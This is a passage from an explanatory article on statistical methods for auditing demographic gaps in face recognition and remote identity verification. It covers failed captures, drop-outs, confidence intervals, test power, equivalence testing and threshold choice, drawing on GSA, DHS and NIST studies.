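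Test conditions also differed. DHS volunteers used three good phones at a test site, while GSA's participants used their own phones in whatever light they had. The vendors in both programmes are mostly anonymous, so readers can't tell how far the products overlap.

Some of GSA's rejections may also have been reasonable. Fatima and colleagues list expired licences among the kinds of error they still planned to analyse. A service may be right to refuse an expired licence even when its holder is genuine.

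In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, Vemury attributes the strong matching results to the US government having tested face recognition independently for decades and shared its findings with developers. Document and liveness checks have had much less of this testing and feedback. His explanation is plausible, though DHS runs such tests and has reason to think well of them.

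A good NIST result for the matcher does not guarantee a buyer that the full process will work. Three of the five GSA products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, but all five rejected more than a tenth of genuine users.

### What the GSA results leave open

The study can't show which step caused the rejections. This matters most for Dingo, where the excess rejections among dark-skinned users could have come from the selfie camera, the liveness check, the portrait on the card or the matcher.

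GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* promised full peer-reviewed results in 2025, including an analysis of which step produced the most false rejections, whether groups differed at each step, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. Searches in December 2026 found no such report. GSA has archived the announcement, and in April 2026 SAIC was still citing the 2024 preprint for the study's results.

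The researchers also mixed known fraudulent transactions into the study to check that vendors hadn't simply tuned their products to let everyone through, but the paper doesn't report how many of these the products missed. Without those results, we can't tell whether Marmot has the lowest rejection rate because it is the best product or because it is the most lenient.

DHS's document tests show why a buyer needs to know both how often a product rejects genuine IDs and how often it accepts fakes. One product wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Strictness did not guarantee security, since another product rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

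Test results also depend on which impostors are used. In the 2024 matching test, impostors of the same sex and race as their target, and of similar age, succeeded about ten times as often as random ones. A product tested only against random impostors could look much safer than it is.

### Counting failed captures

Suppose the software can't find a face on someone's driving licence. There is then no pair of photos to compare, so the case doesn't enter the FNMR at all. The person still doesn't get the account. The rate that matters to users has to include both kinds of failure:

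false rejection rate = failed-capture rate + (1 − failed-capture rate) × FNMR

Here a failed capture means any case in which the process never gets two usable face images. The formula leaves out rejections by the document and liveness checks, so an auditor would have to add those rejections.

Leaving failed captures out can hide a gap completely. In this invented example, the matcher treats two groups exactly alike:

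| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed captures | 50 | 200 |
| People who reach the matcher | 950 | 800 |
| False non-matches | 19 | 16 |
| FNMR | 2% | 2% |
| All false rejections | 69 (6.9%) | 216 (21.6%) |

A report on the matcher alone would show no gap, even though group B's members are about three times as likely to be turned away. The exclusion can even make the worse-served group look better, if its remaining pairs are easier to match than the other group's.

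The same thing can happen to whole products. DHS measured selfie extraction in 2024 for 48 combinations of 16 systems and three phones. Its matching results cover only 30 combinations, because six systems didn't produce usable results on every measure. With controlled selfies, 23 of the 30 (77%) met the 1% benchmark for matching. If the 18 missing combinations count as failures, the share is 48%.

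A developer trying to improve a matcher needs the FNMR by itself, while anyone deciding whether to use the process with the public needs the total. The GSA study and Howard and colleagues' liveness study both measured the total.

An auditor also has to decide how to count second attempts. If one in five captures fails and retries are independent, one person in 25 fails twice. But someone who tries again with the same phone in the same room may well get the same result. GSA's participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no cue to try again. A live service that invites people to retake a bad photo might reject fewer of them in the end. The fairest measure is probably the share of people who never get through, reported alongside how many attempts the others needed.

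### People who give up

The GSA results cover only people who completed the process with all five products. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out people who quit partway through, for technical or personal reasons, may have made the error rates too low.

The effect could be large. Marmot rejected 10.5% of 3,991 people, or about 419. If another 200 people had quit because Marmot couldn't photograph their ID, counting them as rejections would raise its rate to 14.8%, close to Badger's and Wombat's. The paper doesn't report how many people left or which product they were using, so the real correction could be much smaller or larger.

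The study's format probably affected who stayed in it. Participants had to repeat the photographs five times for $25, according to Biometric Update's *US studies possible accessibility hurdles for remote ID verification*. Some people who would have managed a single check may have quit out of boredom, which has nothing to do with any product's accuracy. Others may have put up with more trouble because they were paid.

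Drop-outs are especially likely to distort the comparison between groups if one group finds the process harder to finish. Blind people are an obvious example, since they have to aim a camera at a card and then at their own face. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines the barriers that blind and low-vision people meet in government identity checks, and describes research on the subject as sparse. GSA's published results aren't broken down by disability, so they can't show whether blind participants failed more often or dropped out.

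A better test would count everyone who starts, record the last step each person reached, and ask those who leave why. Where the reason is unknown, the auditor can calculate the rejection rate twice, once counting all of these drop-outs as rejections and once counting none. If a gap between two groups appears in only one of the calculations, the auditor can't tell whether it exists.

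## Telling a real difference from chance

Even a test that counts every rejection covers only a sample of the people who will use the system, and another sample would give slightly different rates. So when a check treats two groups the same way, their measured rates will still rarely be identical. Before calling a gap real, an auditor has to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The uncertainty in one rate

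Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10 of 100 people. The best estimate of its false rejection rate is 10%, but the rate among all users could easily be 7% or 14%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The simplest version is:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people)

Here that gives 10% ± 5.9 percentage points, or 4.1–15.9%. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many people.

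This formula fails when errors are rare. If the check rejects nobody, the part under the square root is zero and the interval has no width, as if the check were certain never to make mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 10 rejections in 100, it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. For zero errors in n cases, its upper end is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84).

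Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used Wilson intervals in a test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. In three of six categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages. Each category had only about 115 of them, so the true rate of false flags could be as high as 3.2%, or 32,000 wrong flags a day on a platform with a million harmless daily messages. The service also flagged no harmless messages in three smaller groups of mixed or transliterated Ukrainian text, where the upper limits of the intervals were between 7.6% and 8.6%. A table that showed only the zeros would make the service look fairer to those writers than to English speakers, whose overall rate was 1.3%, when the real difference is that the test included fewer of the Ukrainian messages.

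To bring the upper end below 1%, an auditor needs about 380 cases without a single error. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,800.

### Many attempts by few people

Testers often ask each volunteer to try several times, which is cheaper than recruiting more people. But someone who fails once is more likely than others to fail again, so ten attempts by one person carry less information than one attempt each by ten people. If everyone makes m attempts, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, then:

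effective number of attempts = people × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 200 people each try ten times and ρ is 0.2. Their 2,000 attempts give about as much information as 714 independent ones. With a 10% rejection rate, the margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 from the simple formula, which treats all 2,000 attempts as independent. However many times these 200 people try, their attempts can't give more information than 1,000 independent ones.

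False matches are harder to handle, because testers usually compare each photo with many others. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated tests with 50 people and five photos of each. Those 250 photos make 30,625 pairs of different people, but the pairs overlap so much that they carry far less information than 30,625 independent pairs would. In one example, the researchers compared two algorithms they had made equally accurate. A tester using intervals that ignored the overlap would have concluded that one was worse.

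Fogliato and colleagues also tested several versions of the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test data. When false rejections were rare, the bootstrap intervals missed the true rate too often. Only a Wilson interval adjusted for the overlap worked in every condition, and they recommend it.

### One margin for many groups

The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. The GSA study of remote identity checks compared 13 categories for each product: five of race, two of gender, three of age and three of skin tone. If a product treated everyone alike and an auditor tested each category separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 49% (1 − 0.95^13). That figure assumes the categories are independent, which isn't quite true because each person belongs to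 several.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It keeps the overall risk below 5% but makes each comparison less sensitive. An auditor making 13 comparisons needs about 1,200 people in each group to tell a 10% rejection rate from 15% with the same reliability, up from 680 for a single comparison.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, use the bootstrap to produce one margin that covers every category at once:

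1. Calculate the overall error rate and the rate in each category.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the people in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Each person brings along all their attempts and all their categories.
3. Recalculate every category's rate in the new sample.
4. Find how far each category has moved from its original rate, and keep only the largest movement.
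5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (1,000 in the GSA study).
6. Take a high percentile of those largest movements as the margin.
7. Flag any category whose original rate differs from the overall rate by more than the margin.

Step 4 accounts for multiple comparisons because the margin describes how far chance is likely to move the unluckiest category's rate, so it widens as categories are added. Step 2 accounts for repeated attempts by resampling people and keeping each person's attempts together. Step 4 also measures each category against its own original rate, so a real gap between two groups doesn't count as random movement.

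Schuckers and colleagues use the 97.5th percentile for what they call 95% bounds. But step 4 already counts movements in both directions, so the chance of a false alarm should be about 2.5%, not 5%. The bounds are wider than 95% bounds need to be, which makes real gaps a little harder to detect.

The margin depends heavily on the size of the smallest group. In one of the team's simulations, 400 people made ten attempts each with a 2.5% error rate. The margin was 2.0 points for an attribute that split them into three categories and 3.5 points for one that split them into six. With 1,200 people, the margins fell to 1.1 and 1.8 points.

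The same team also offers a version that uses ratios, but it breaks down when errors are few. With 400 people in six categories, a group's error rate had to be more than 500 times the average to stand out, compared with 2.8 times with 1,200 people. Even the ordinary version becomes unreliable when errors are very rare. A group with no errors in the test has none in any resample either, so it adds nothing to the margin, even if the group is small.

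### What the GSA margins allow

The method suits the GSA study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, because false rejections were common in it, but the resulting margins are wide. Badger's margin was 7.9 points on either side of its average false rejection rate of 14.3%. If Badger had wrongly rejected 22% of one group and 7% of another, it would still have counted as equitable, even though the first group's rate was about three times as high.

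The margins also differ between products, which makes the verdicts hard to compare. Two groups exceeded Dingo's upper bound of 21.3%. With Badger's margin, that bound would have been 23.7%. Fatima and colleagues say that the number of people in each subgroup affects the margin most, and they had removed some participants from some products' results. So a product can pass either because it treats groups alike or because the test included too few people to detect a difference.

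With more data, the method can detect much smaller differences. Schuckers and colleagues applied it to police photos of 13,160 people, matched with open-source software. The overall false non-match rate (FNMR) was 2.96%, with a margin of only 0.94 points. The rates for white people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) were well outside that margin.

The GSA bounds limit false alarms within each product but not across all five. If each product has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the study could be as high as 12.5%. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend the same approach for audits of insurers, with corrections within each company's audit but not across companies. That is reasonable when each company is responsible only for its own product, but a reader who picks the most striking result from all five should be more careful. Wombat's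 unusually low rate for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders is the kind of isolated result that chance sometimes produces. Dingo's result is more convincing because three other products came close to the same problem.

### How many people a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Suppose a check rejects 10% of one group and 15% of another, and an auditor samples 200 people from each. The usual significance test will detect the gap only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the auditor will report no significant difference, even though the second group's rejection rate is 50% higher.

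Auditors commonly aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk.

| Rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
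| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The more accurate the check, the larger the test has to be, because telling a real difference from chance depends on the number of errors. In both of the last two rows, the auditor would expect about 23 errors in the better-served group and 46 in the other. If errors are ten times rarer, the auditor has to test ten times as many people to find the same number.

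These numbers make some rules very hard to check. NIST's guidelines say that face verification should perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. If the overall false non-match rate is exactly 1%, the limit for a group is 1.25%. To distinguish a group with a 1.25% rate from the population, an auditor would need to test about 13,000 of its members, even if the auditor knew the overall rate perfectly. The GSA study had 3,991 participants in total. A laboratory test can detect a group whose error rate is several times the average, but only stored photos or records from a live service are likely to supply enough people to check a 25% limit.

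An audit should therefore report its power along with its result. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) calculates the power of each comparison in a vendor's evaluation of software that handles prior authorization (the approval of medical treatment in advance), because the subgroups varied so much in size. The most useful figure is the power to detect a gap of a size chosen beforehand, which shows readers what the test could have missed.

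### Asking for proof of equality

The usual test assumes there is no gap and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. Huang and Hooker point out that this can't provide positive evidence of fairness. The test misses serious gaps when the sample is small and flags gaps too small to matter when it is very large. It also gives vendors an incentive to test few people, because that is the easiest way to pass.

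An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance. The vendor has to supply enough evidence to reject that. Drug regulators already use the approach to decide whether two medicines have equivalent effects in the body. The auditor chooses the tolerance before seeing any data, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately with a 5% risk of error.) There are three possible results:

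- **Pass:** the whole interval is inside the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the limit.

Suppose the tolerance is five points in either direction, and a check rejects 10% of one group in the test and 12% of another. The verdict then depends on the number of people:

| People in each group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Usual test | Equivalence test |
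|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No difference detected | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No difference detected | Pass |
| 10,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Difference detected | Pass |

The usual test detects no difference with either 200 or 1,000 people, but with 200 a gap of seven points is still possible. With 10,000 people it detects a difference that everyone had agreed in advance to tolerate. Badger's smallest groups in the GSA study would probably have been in the first row, with too few people to justify a pass.

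Equivalence testing doesn't necessarily require more people than the usual test. If both true rates are 10%, about 620 people in each group give an 80% chance of passing with a five-point tolerance, slightly fewer than the usual test needs to detect a five-point gap. If the true rates differ by two points, the same chance of passing requires about 1,340 people in each group. Vendors benefit from testing more people if their product's true gap is within the tolerance, because a larger sample makes it more likely to pass.

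Very small groups remain a problem, since no affordable test may be able to clear a product for them. A regulator that treated "insufficient information" as a failure would discourage vendors from reporting on small groups at all. Treating it as a pass would give vendors a reason to recruit as few people from those groups as possible. Huang and Hooker say this result should lead to more data collection or a further step agreed in advance, which seems right.

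The choice of tolerance can make an equivalence test almost meaningless. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a developer's paper, compares a detector's accuracy on speakers of different genders, ages and regions. It counts two groups as equivalent if the 99% interval for the difference lies within two percentage points, and describes a pass as showing "a genuine absence of group-dependent effects". A pass doesn't show that, because a large enough test would also declare two groups equivalent if the detector made errors on 1% of one and 2.5% of the other, which is two and a half times the rate. A two-point tolerance that is strict for a check that fails 15% of the time is loose for one that fails 1% of the time.

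Results near the tolerance can also change when the same model runs with different numerical settings, such as lower precision. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tests this for fairness verdicts, with a gap of five points as the pass-or-fail limit. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit, six changed, while none of the other 43 did. Equivalence verdicts were less stable. One model passed at the high precision that the audit used as its reference, with the whole interval inside the tolerance, but did not pass in a compressed 8-bit format. An auditor should therefore test the version that people will use.

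The amount of evidence needed also depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) argues that certifying a violation and screening for possible ones need different statistical standards. A regulator about to fine a vendor should worry most about a false alarm, while an engineer deciding which groups to examine next should worry more about missing a violation and can accept weaker evidence.

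### Why the gap between best and worst is inflated

Many audits summarise their results as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. On average, this overstates the true gap, because chance helps determine which groups come out best and worst.

Suppose a check rejects 10% of people in each of ten groups, and a test includes 100 people from each. Each group's observed rate will typically differ from 10% by about three points. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten observed rates will average about 3.1 times that, or 9.2 points, even though the true gap is zero.

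Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) obtained the same figure by simulation in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They studied text filters in different languages, but the statistics apply to any kind of group. The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, when every group has a true error rate of 10%.

| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
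|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, the company whose service Tuzhykov tested, so they have a commercial interest in how people measure such systems. This matters little here because anyone can check the table with the standard formula for the range of a bell curve.

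The inflation can also make outcomes look more unequal across one attribute than another. An audit that divides the same people into five age bands and then into 20 language groups will tend to find a larger gap between languages, even if neither attribute makes any difference.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already shown that the problem affects many common measures of inequality between groups. They proved it for several and demonstrated it by simulation for the rest, including the best-to-worst gap and the best-to-worst ratio. The variance, which averages the squared distances of the groups from their mean, is the easiest to correct:

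expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

An auditor can estimate the last term from the group sizes and subtract it.

A confidence interval around the observed gap, usually computed with the bootstrap, is an unreliable test of whether the gap is real. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for ten groups. When the true gap was zero, the 95% interval never included zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero. When the true gap was ten points, the interval included it only 64–76% of the time.

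Resampling exaggerates the differences between groups further, because each resample adds chance variation to what was already in the original sample. Lum and colleagues measured the effect on the variance between groups in simulations with 100 groups. When all groups had the same true rate, the ordinary bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the sampling variance once. They then developed a "double-corrected" estimate, which subtracts the chance variation from both the original sample and the resampling. Its intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

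The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The ordinary intervals indicated that the model's success at identifying high earners varied by race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data were consistent with no variation.

(The method of Schuckers and colleagues also uses the bootstrap but avoids this trap. It uses resampling to find out how far groups stray by chance, and then compares the original rates with that distance.)

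Sabadin and colleagues propose a permutation test for the best-to-worst gap. The auditor pools all the outcomes, shuffles them, and reassigns them to groups of the original sizes, so any gap in the shuffled data must be due to chance. The average gap across thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect if the check treats everyone equally. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. In the example with ten groups of 100, an observed gap of nine points would be unremarkable.

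They recommend reporting the observed gap, the expected gap and the difference between them, along with each group's error rate, number of cases and Wilson interval. The worst-served group's rate should get particular attention. However, readers shouldn't treat the difference as an estimate of the true gap. Suppose nine groups have a 10% error rate and the tenth has 40%, with 100 people in each. The observed gap will be about 34 points on average and the expected gap about 10, which leaves 24 when the true gap is 30. Chance inflates a gap most when the groups are equal, so subtracting the expected gap overcorrects when they aren't.

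Shuffling single outcomes also gives the wrong answer when cases are related. Many text tests fill a few sentence templates with different words, and a filter that mishandles a template may fail on every sentence made from it. In one part of the team's own test, each language had about 140 sentences but only about 20 templates. Shuffling whole templates raised the gap expected from chance to 1.7 times what it would have been for independent sentences. The equivalent for face checks is to shuffle people, keeping each person's attempts together.

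An audit needs about 200 cases per group to have 80% power to detect a single group with an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that group's rate is 15%, the audit needs about 800 cases per group. An audit that measures both false rejections and misses needs that many harmless cases and that many harmful cases in each group.

An auditor can compare each group with a fixed benchmark instead of measuring the gap between the best and worst groups. FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* describes this as one of the options in the international standard for measuring demographic differences. With a fixed benchmark, chance variation in the best group's result doesn't affect how the other groups are judged, though testing many groups still makes it more likely that one fails by chance.

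### Pooling small groups

When a group is too small to measure alone, an auditor can borrow information from the others with a hierarchical model. The model assumes that the groups' true rates differ but cluster around a common average. It then estimates each group's rate as a compromise:

estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate

The weight w equals the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Large groups mostly keep their own rate, while small ones move towards the average.

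Suppose the overall rejection rate is 10% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by three percentage points. A check rejects 10 of the 50 people in one group, or 20%. The observed rate gets a weight of one-third, so the model's estimate is 13.3%. If the group had 1,000 people and the same observed rate, the weight would be about 0.91 and the estimate 19.1%.

Pooling information across groups usually improves accuracy, since extreme results in small groups are often luck. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes its use in drug trials, where researchers want to know whether a treatment works equally well in 10 to 30 subgroups. Regulators' guidance mentions the method, and evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones. The liveness study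 by Howard and colleagues used a related model for vendors and phones.

Pooling also helps with overlapping groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates error rates from the attributes that groups share, so results for all women and for all older people help estimate the rate for older women. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

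Pooling understates the problem for any small group that the check really does serve badly, and audits are done largely to find such groups. If the true rate in the group of 50 is 20%, the pooled estimate leaves out two-thirds of a real gap. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that pooling helps when a group's own estimate is noisy and its true rate is close to the average, and hurts when the true rate is far from the average. By the paper's formula, pooling makes the estimate for the group of 50 worse, on average, if its true rate is more than about 7.6 points above the overall rate.

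The model's uncertainty intervals may also be too narrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test results, found this in simulations of small ethnic groups within US states, where the standard hierarchical model also pulled estimates towards the average. The study's alternative borrows less information across groups when they differ, which gives more realistic intervals but less precise estimates.

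An auditor who pools should therefore publish each group's raw count next to the pooled estimate. A reader who sees "10 of 50 rejected, pooled estimate 13.3%" knows that the group may have a serious problem and that testing more of its members is the way to find out.

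## Setting a threshold and expressing the gap as a number

An error rate depends on the threshold the operator chose. Moving the threshold changes the two error rates and the gap between groups. Which of two products looks fairer can also depend on how an auditor expresses that gap as a number.

### One threshold for everyone

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how often pairs of different people score as high. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) calculates this for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With a 2024 algorithm, fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high as Lennon's two photos. With one 2014 algorithm, 48% would, so no usable threshold would have accepted his photos as a match.

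Operators usually set the threshold according to how many false matches they can tolerate. In its rules for logins, NIST explains that they tend to choose a low false match rate (FMR) because a genuine user who fails can often try again or use another method.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, different-person pairs score 0 on average and same-person pairs score 6. In group B, both averages are half a point higher.

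| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs, group A | Same, group B | False non-match rate (FNMR), group A | Same, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 23 | 135 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4.0 | 3 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 4.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 6.7% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 removes more than 97% of the false matches in both groups but makes false rejections at least ten times as common. At every threshold in the table, group B has more false matches and group A has more false rejections. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* illustrates the same pattern with two groups that share one threshold.

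The threshold also affects how large the gap looks. At 3.5, group B's FMR is about six times group A's, and at 4.5 it is about nine times, but the difference between them falls from 112 false matches per 100,000 pairs to 3. An operator and a critic could therefore disagree about whether raising the threshold narrowed the gap, and both be truthful, if one used the difference and the other used the ratio.

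This trade-off holds when the photos stay the same, but worse photos can raise both error rates at once. Grother shows that both rates rise as a face turns away from the camera, and warns that very low-resolution photos of two different people can get a high similarity score.

### The gaps NIST has measured

In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that false match rates (FMRs) often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates (FNMRs), which measure false rejections, usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photos from immigration applications, FMRs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In US police photos, they were highest for American Indians. FMRs were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults.

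The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, objected that such ratios look large only in relative terms. It pointed out that nearly all the comparisons between countries, outside Somalia, had FMRs below 1%. But a rate just under 1% is still too high for a login, because it is almost 100 times NIST's current limit.

Grother's 2026 slides show that large gaps remain in the false match rate (FMR) of one algorithm, tested at a single threshold on photos of men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, so the Ghanaian rate is about 15 times the Polish one. When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was at most about 1 in a million. An impostor therefore has the best chance with the account of someone from the same part of the world, and a test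 that pairs people at random would miss most of that risk.

Those figures come from one algorithm, and algorithms differ a great deal. NIST reports, in its results for software that searches a whole database for a face, a false-hit rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, and a rate about 19 times higher for West African women. Elsewhere in the same table, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

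Group sizes in the database explain part of these gaps, because a larger group offers more chances of a false hit. NIST's database held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, which would account for a factor of roughly three, far less than 200. It held only about 11,000 West African women, so the factor of 19 probably understates how much worse the software is at telling them apart.

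NIST now publishes each algorithm's best and worst false non-match rates (FNMRs) by region of birth, but these are hard to combine with the FMRs. The FNMRs come from comparing medium-quality airport photos with good portraits, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. The FMRs come from comparing good portraits with each other, at a threshold that gives 3 in 100,000. Grother and colleagues argued in 2019 that reports should give both error rates for each group at the same threshold. NIST's tables don't do this, so a buyer can't use them to find both error rates that a single system would produce for one group.

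Current gaps in false non-matches can be small in absolute terms. In the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 matching test, no group's median false non-match rate (FNMR) was above 0.35%.

### Who each error harms

A false rejection at a login harms the person in front of the camera, while a false match harms the owner of the account that the impostor gets into. In the bell-curve example, a shared threshold locks out more members of group A and leaves group B's accounts less secure. Group A's members will notice and complain, but group B's may not find out until someone breaks in, so an operator who relies on complaints will hear only about the lockouts.

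When software searches for a person's face in a list of people, a false match can harm the person searched for, the person on the list, or both. NIST gives the example of a traveller who goes to the wrong gate, matches somebody else's booking and flies to the wrong city. Other false matches lead to eviction from a shop or wrongful arrest. A false non-match can help someone, such as a person who was refused a visa and applies again under a second name.

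In some police searches the threshold has no effect on who is returned. The operator sets it to zero, and the software lists, say, the 50 most similar faces for a human reviewer, whose errors are the ones that matter. Grother and colleagues note that gaps in the algorithm's false matches are immaterial in this case, because every search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong candidates.

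### A separate threshold for each group

If one threshold gives two groups different error rates, one remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 4 for group A and 4.5 for group B gives both groups 3 false matches per 100,000 pairs and an FNMR of 2.3%.

It works because both of group B's curves moved by the same amount. A group C might instead have different-person scores half a point higher than group A's but same-person scores no higher. A threshold of 4.5 would then give group C the same FMR as group A, but an FNMR of 6.7%, nearly three times group A's. A threshold of 4 would give the two groups equal FNMRs, but group C's FMR would be seven times group A's. The operator can equalise either rate, but only software that separates group C's faces better would equalise both.

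Using a different threshold for each group is also difficult in practice, because the system has to know which group a person belongs to. NIST requires identity services to use one fixed threshold and calls changing it for each group "not feasible". Software could guess the group from the photo, but guesses can be poor. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* describes an attempt to label celebrity photos this way, which the researcher abandoned because the classifier was right only 54% of the time. If the system asked people instead, an impostor could claim to belong to the group with the lowest threshold.

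The law is a further obstacle. European data protection law requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis for processing sensitive data such as ethnicity (Marshalkin, 2026, *Position*). Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which develops age-estimation software. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, which seems to rule out software that guesses someone's race to choose a threshold. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. That rule doesn't cover logins, but an operator who openly held one race to a stricter standard could expect a legal challenge.

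The case for separate thresholds is stronger than these objections suggest, because a shared threshold already gives some people weaker security than others. But I expect most operators would make more progress by changing the software.

Separate thresholds also distort evaluations. Many academic studies report each group's FNMR at the threshold that gives that group a chosen FMR. Grother and colleagues object that this hides differences in false matches and misstates false rejections, because real systems apply one threshold to everybody. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about studies that choose the most accurate threshold for each group. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, they call the results overly optimistic but note that most papers still use the method.

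Comparing groups at separate thresholds can hide a large gap in their FMRs at a shared threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open-source language models that accept images, asking each to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two face photos showed the same person. It then reported each group's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where that group's FMR and FNMR are the same. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an equal error rate of 21% for Asian faces and 35% for African faces in one dataset, a gap of 14 points. With one threshold for everybody, the gap between the highest and lowest group FMRs was 48 points.

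### Adjusting the scores instead

An operator can also leave the threshold alone and adjust the scores. Forensic examiners do something similar when they convert a score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the photos show the same person than if they show different people. In the forensic study, a single conversion formula overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, and the difference between the two groups was more than fivefold. Fitting a separate formula to each group did not improve the overall accuracy of the likelihood ratios, and an examiner would have to decide which group a suspect belonged to.

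The study also tested an adjustment that needs no group labels:

1. Compare the new photo with 600 faces of mixed origin.
2. Take the 100 highest scores, and calculate their mean and standard deviation.
3. Subtract that mean from the score being judged, and divide the result by the standard deviation.

A face that resembles many others therefore needs a higher raw score to pass. On simulated security video, this cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group FMRs from 33 to 12, and the FNMR from 53% to 30%. On real faces at security-camera quality, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

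But when the researcher applied the adjustment to real surveillance images, using a conversion formula fitted to synthetic ones, 4–7% of different-person pairs got a likelihood ratio that wrongly favoured a match. A milder version, which used all 600 comparison faces, did this in only 0.5% of pairs.

Retraining avoids having to adjust scores afterwards. Linghu and colleagues found that balancing the training photos between groups was not enough to produce the fairest system. They added a training step that pushes apart the most similar-looking different people within each group, because those pairs cause the false matches. They report smaller gaps between groups, with competitive accuracy. The method needs group labels during training but not in use.

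### Six ways to summarise a gap

Biometric Update reported in 2022, in Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, that bias in face recognition had decreased but that the size of the improvement was hard even to measure. Part of the difficulty is that there are many ways to reduce a list of group error rates to one number. For K groups with error rates e₁ to e_K, the common ones are:

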